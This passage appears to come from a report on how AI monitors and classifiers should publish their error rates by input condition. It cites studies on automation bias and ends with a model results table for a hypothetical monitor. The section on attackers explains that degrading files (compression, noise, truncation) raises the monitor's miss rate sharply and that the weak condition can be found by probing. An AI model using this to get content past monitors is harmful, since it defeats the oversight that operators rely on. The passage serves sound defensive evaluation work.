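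More detail can also increase reliance on wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI that was right on 75% of trials. When the AI gave separate, explained advice for each type of data, participants followed correct advice more often (77.4% instead of 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% instead of 43.8%). Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because most of the advice was right. If the same two changes occurred with a system that was right less than about 47% of the time, appropriate reliance would fall. Flags on degraded inputs have a precision of 3%, far below that level.

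General warnings seem to do very little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of whether people notice false information from chatbots. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Blanchard and colleagues find targeted information about where a system fails more promising, but their main example is the 2023 experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. They also note that no study has varied the subject of the content to see whether people check some subjects more carefully.

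A model's abstentions also affect the people who use it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and asked which of three treatments each needed. The clinicians judged three cases alone, then six with AI. For one group, the system hid its wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

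On the decisions where the AI was mostly wrong, clinicians alone were 62% accurate. Seeing the AI's predictions lowered this to 50%, and hiding them brought it back only to 55%. False positives returned to their usual level, but clinicians still left patients who needed treatment untreated more often than when they worked alone. The effect was greatest among those who had not used AI in their practice. Perhaps some of them took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although every participant in that group had confirmed in advance that it did not mean this. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue may explain part of the difference from the clinicians' own baseline, but not differences between the two AI groups.

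A reviewer of AI outputs could make the same mistake. If a monitor puts a red mark on flagged messages and nothing on the rest, the reviewer can't tell whether it cleared an unmarked message or abstained. The display should distinguish "not flagged" from "not judged", and the operator should measure what reviewers miss among the items the monitor did not judge.

### Would a score for each item be enough?

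Some developers would replace the table with a calibrated score. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual share of bad items, so that 30% of the items scored at 30% are bad. An operator could then apply the cost rule to each item without knowing its condition.

This works only if the score is calibrated within each condition. Suppose the hypothetical monitor gives every flag a 35% probability of being right, and a tenth of its traffic is degraded. The score is calibrated overall, since 35% of the flags are right. But a flag is right 66% of the time on a clean input and 3% of the time on a degraded one, so an operator who blocks every file with a score above 9% would wrongly block thousands of degraded files. Somebody has to divide the results by condition to discover this.

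A developer can answer by giving the calibration model the condition as an input, so that it returns 66% for one flag and 3% for the other. That may well be the best format for a person judging single items, and in the income experiment the confidence score did at least as well as the per-condition figure. But the score depends on an assumed base rate, so it is wrong for a customer whose base rate differs. That customer can use the two error rates to recalculate it. A calibrated score can also be uninformative. A monitor that gives every item a score of 1% is perfectly calibrated at a base rate of 1% but detects nothing, which a table of miss rates would show. Buyers and auditors therefore need the table even if users see only the score.

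### Attackers who read the table

Publishing the table could also help people evade the monitor. Someone with no technical skill could read one row and learn to degrade their files. If all the attackers facing the hypothetical monitor did this, its miss rate would rise from 5% to 60%.

The danger is real, but withholding the table gives limited protection, because anyone who can submit files and see which ones get through can find the weak condition by trial and error. Kramár and colleagues published their probes' failures by type of prompt, and they concede that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. Withholding the table is more useful when attackers get few attempts or no feedback.

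How the operator handles degraded files matters more than whether the table is published. If the system abstains on these files and lets them through, attackers have a reliable way past the monitor even if the table stays private. If it holds them for review or asks for a better copy, attackers gain much less by degrading a file. A sudden rise in the share of degraded files is also a warning, and the operator can detect it without labels, which are needed to detect a rise in misses.

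The operator should also summarise the rows differently for false positives and for misses. An average weighted by local traffic is a fair estimate of the false-positive rate, because harmless users do not choose their input condition to cause false alarms. Attackers can choose a condition to avoid detection, so the operator should plan for the highest miss rate in the table. The miss rate may be even higher in an untested condition.

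A developer should publish false-positive rates for every condition, because they matter most to people who may face a wrongful accusation and usually help attackers less than miss rates do. Where attackers have few opportunities to probe the system, the developer could show the detailed miss rates only to customers, auditors and regulators. The published rates can still reveal something about misses, because a very low false-positive rate in one language can be a sign that the monitor flags almost nothing in that language.

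### A model report table

A useful table has to be short enough to read. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions of an AI's failures be simple, limited to common or serious failures, and specific about what the user should do. Stringham and colleagues suggest measuring the share of all errors that each condition accounts for, which helps in choosing the rows. In the hypothetical test of 10,000 harmless and 1,000 bad items, degraded inputs made up a tenth of each class but accounted for 73% of the false positives and 57% of the misses, so the table should include a row for them.

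The table should include precision at a stated base rate, because readers are bad at working it out. Behzad and colleagues cite research on the base-rate fallacy, in which people judge evidence that something is present without considering how common it is. A customer with a different base rate can recalculate the precision from the other columns.

The text around the table should give the monitor's version, the test date and the source of the items. It should also explain how the software assigns an item to a condition, and how the evaluator counted timeouts and files that failed to load. If several items came from one source, the intervals need to allow for that.

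Here is such a table for the hypothetical monitor, with 95% Wilson intervals. It includes a row for an untested condition, because readers could take a missing row to mean that the condition had no problems.

| Condition | Harmless / bad items tested | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Threshold | Precision at a 1% base rate | Advice for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9,000 / 900 | 0.5% (0.37% to 0.67%) | 5% (3.8% to 6.6%) | 0.80 | 66% | Act on a flag if a wrong block costs less than about twice the loss it would prevent. An unflagged item is probably harmless. |
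| Degraded by compression, noise or truncation | 1,000 / 100 | 12% (10.1% to 14.2%) | 60% (50% to 69%) | 0.80 | 3% | Do not block on a flag alone. Ask for a better copy or send the item to review. Do not treat an unflagged item as cleared. |
| Re-recorded | 0 / 0 | not tested | not tested | none | unknown | Return "not judged" and send the item to review. |
| All tested items, 10% degraded | 10,000 / 1,000 | 1.65% (1.4% to 1.9%) | 10.5% (8.7% to 12.6%) | 0.80 | 35% | Do not use for decisions about single items. Recalculate for the local mix of conditions. |
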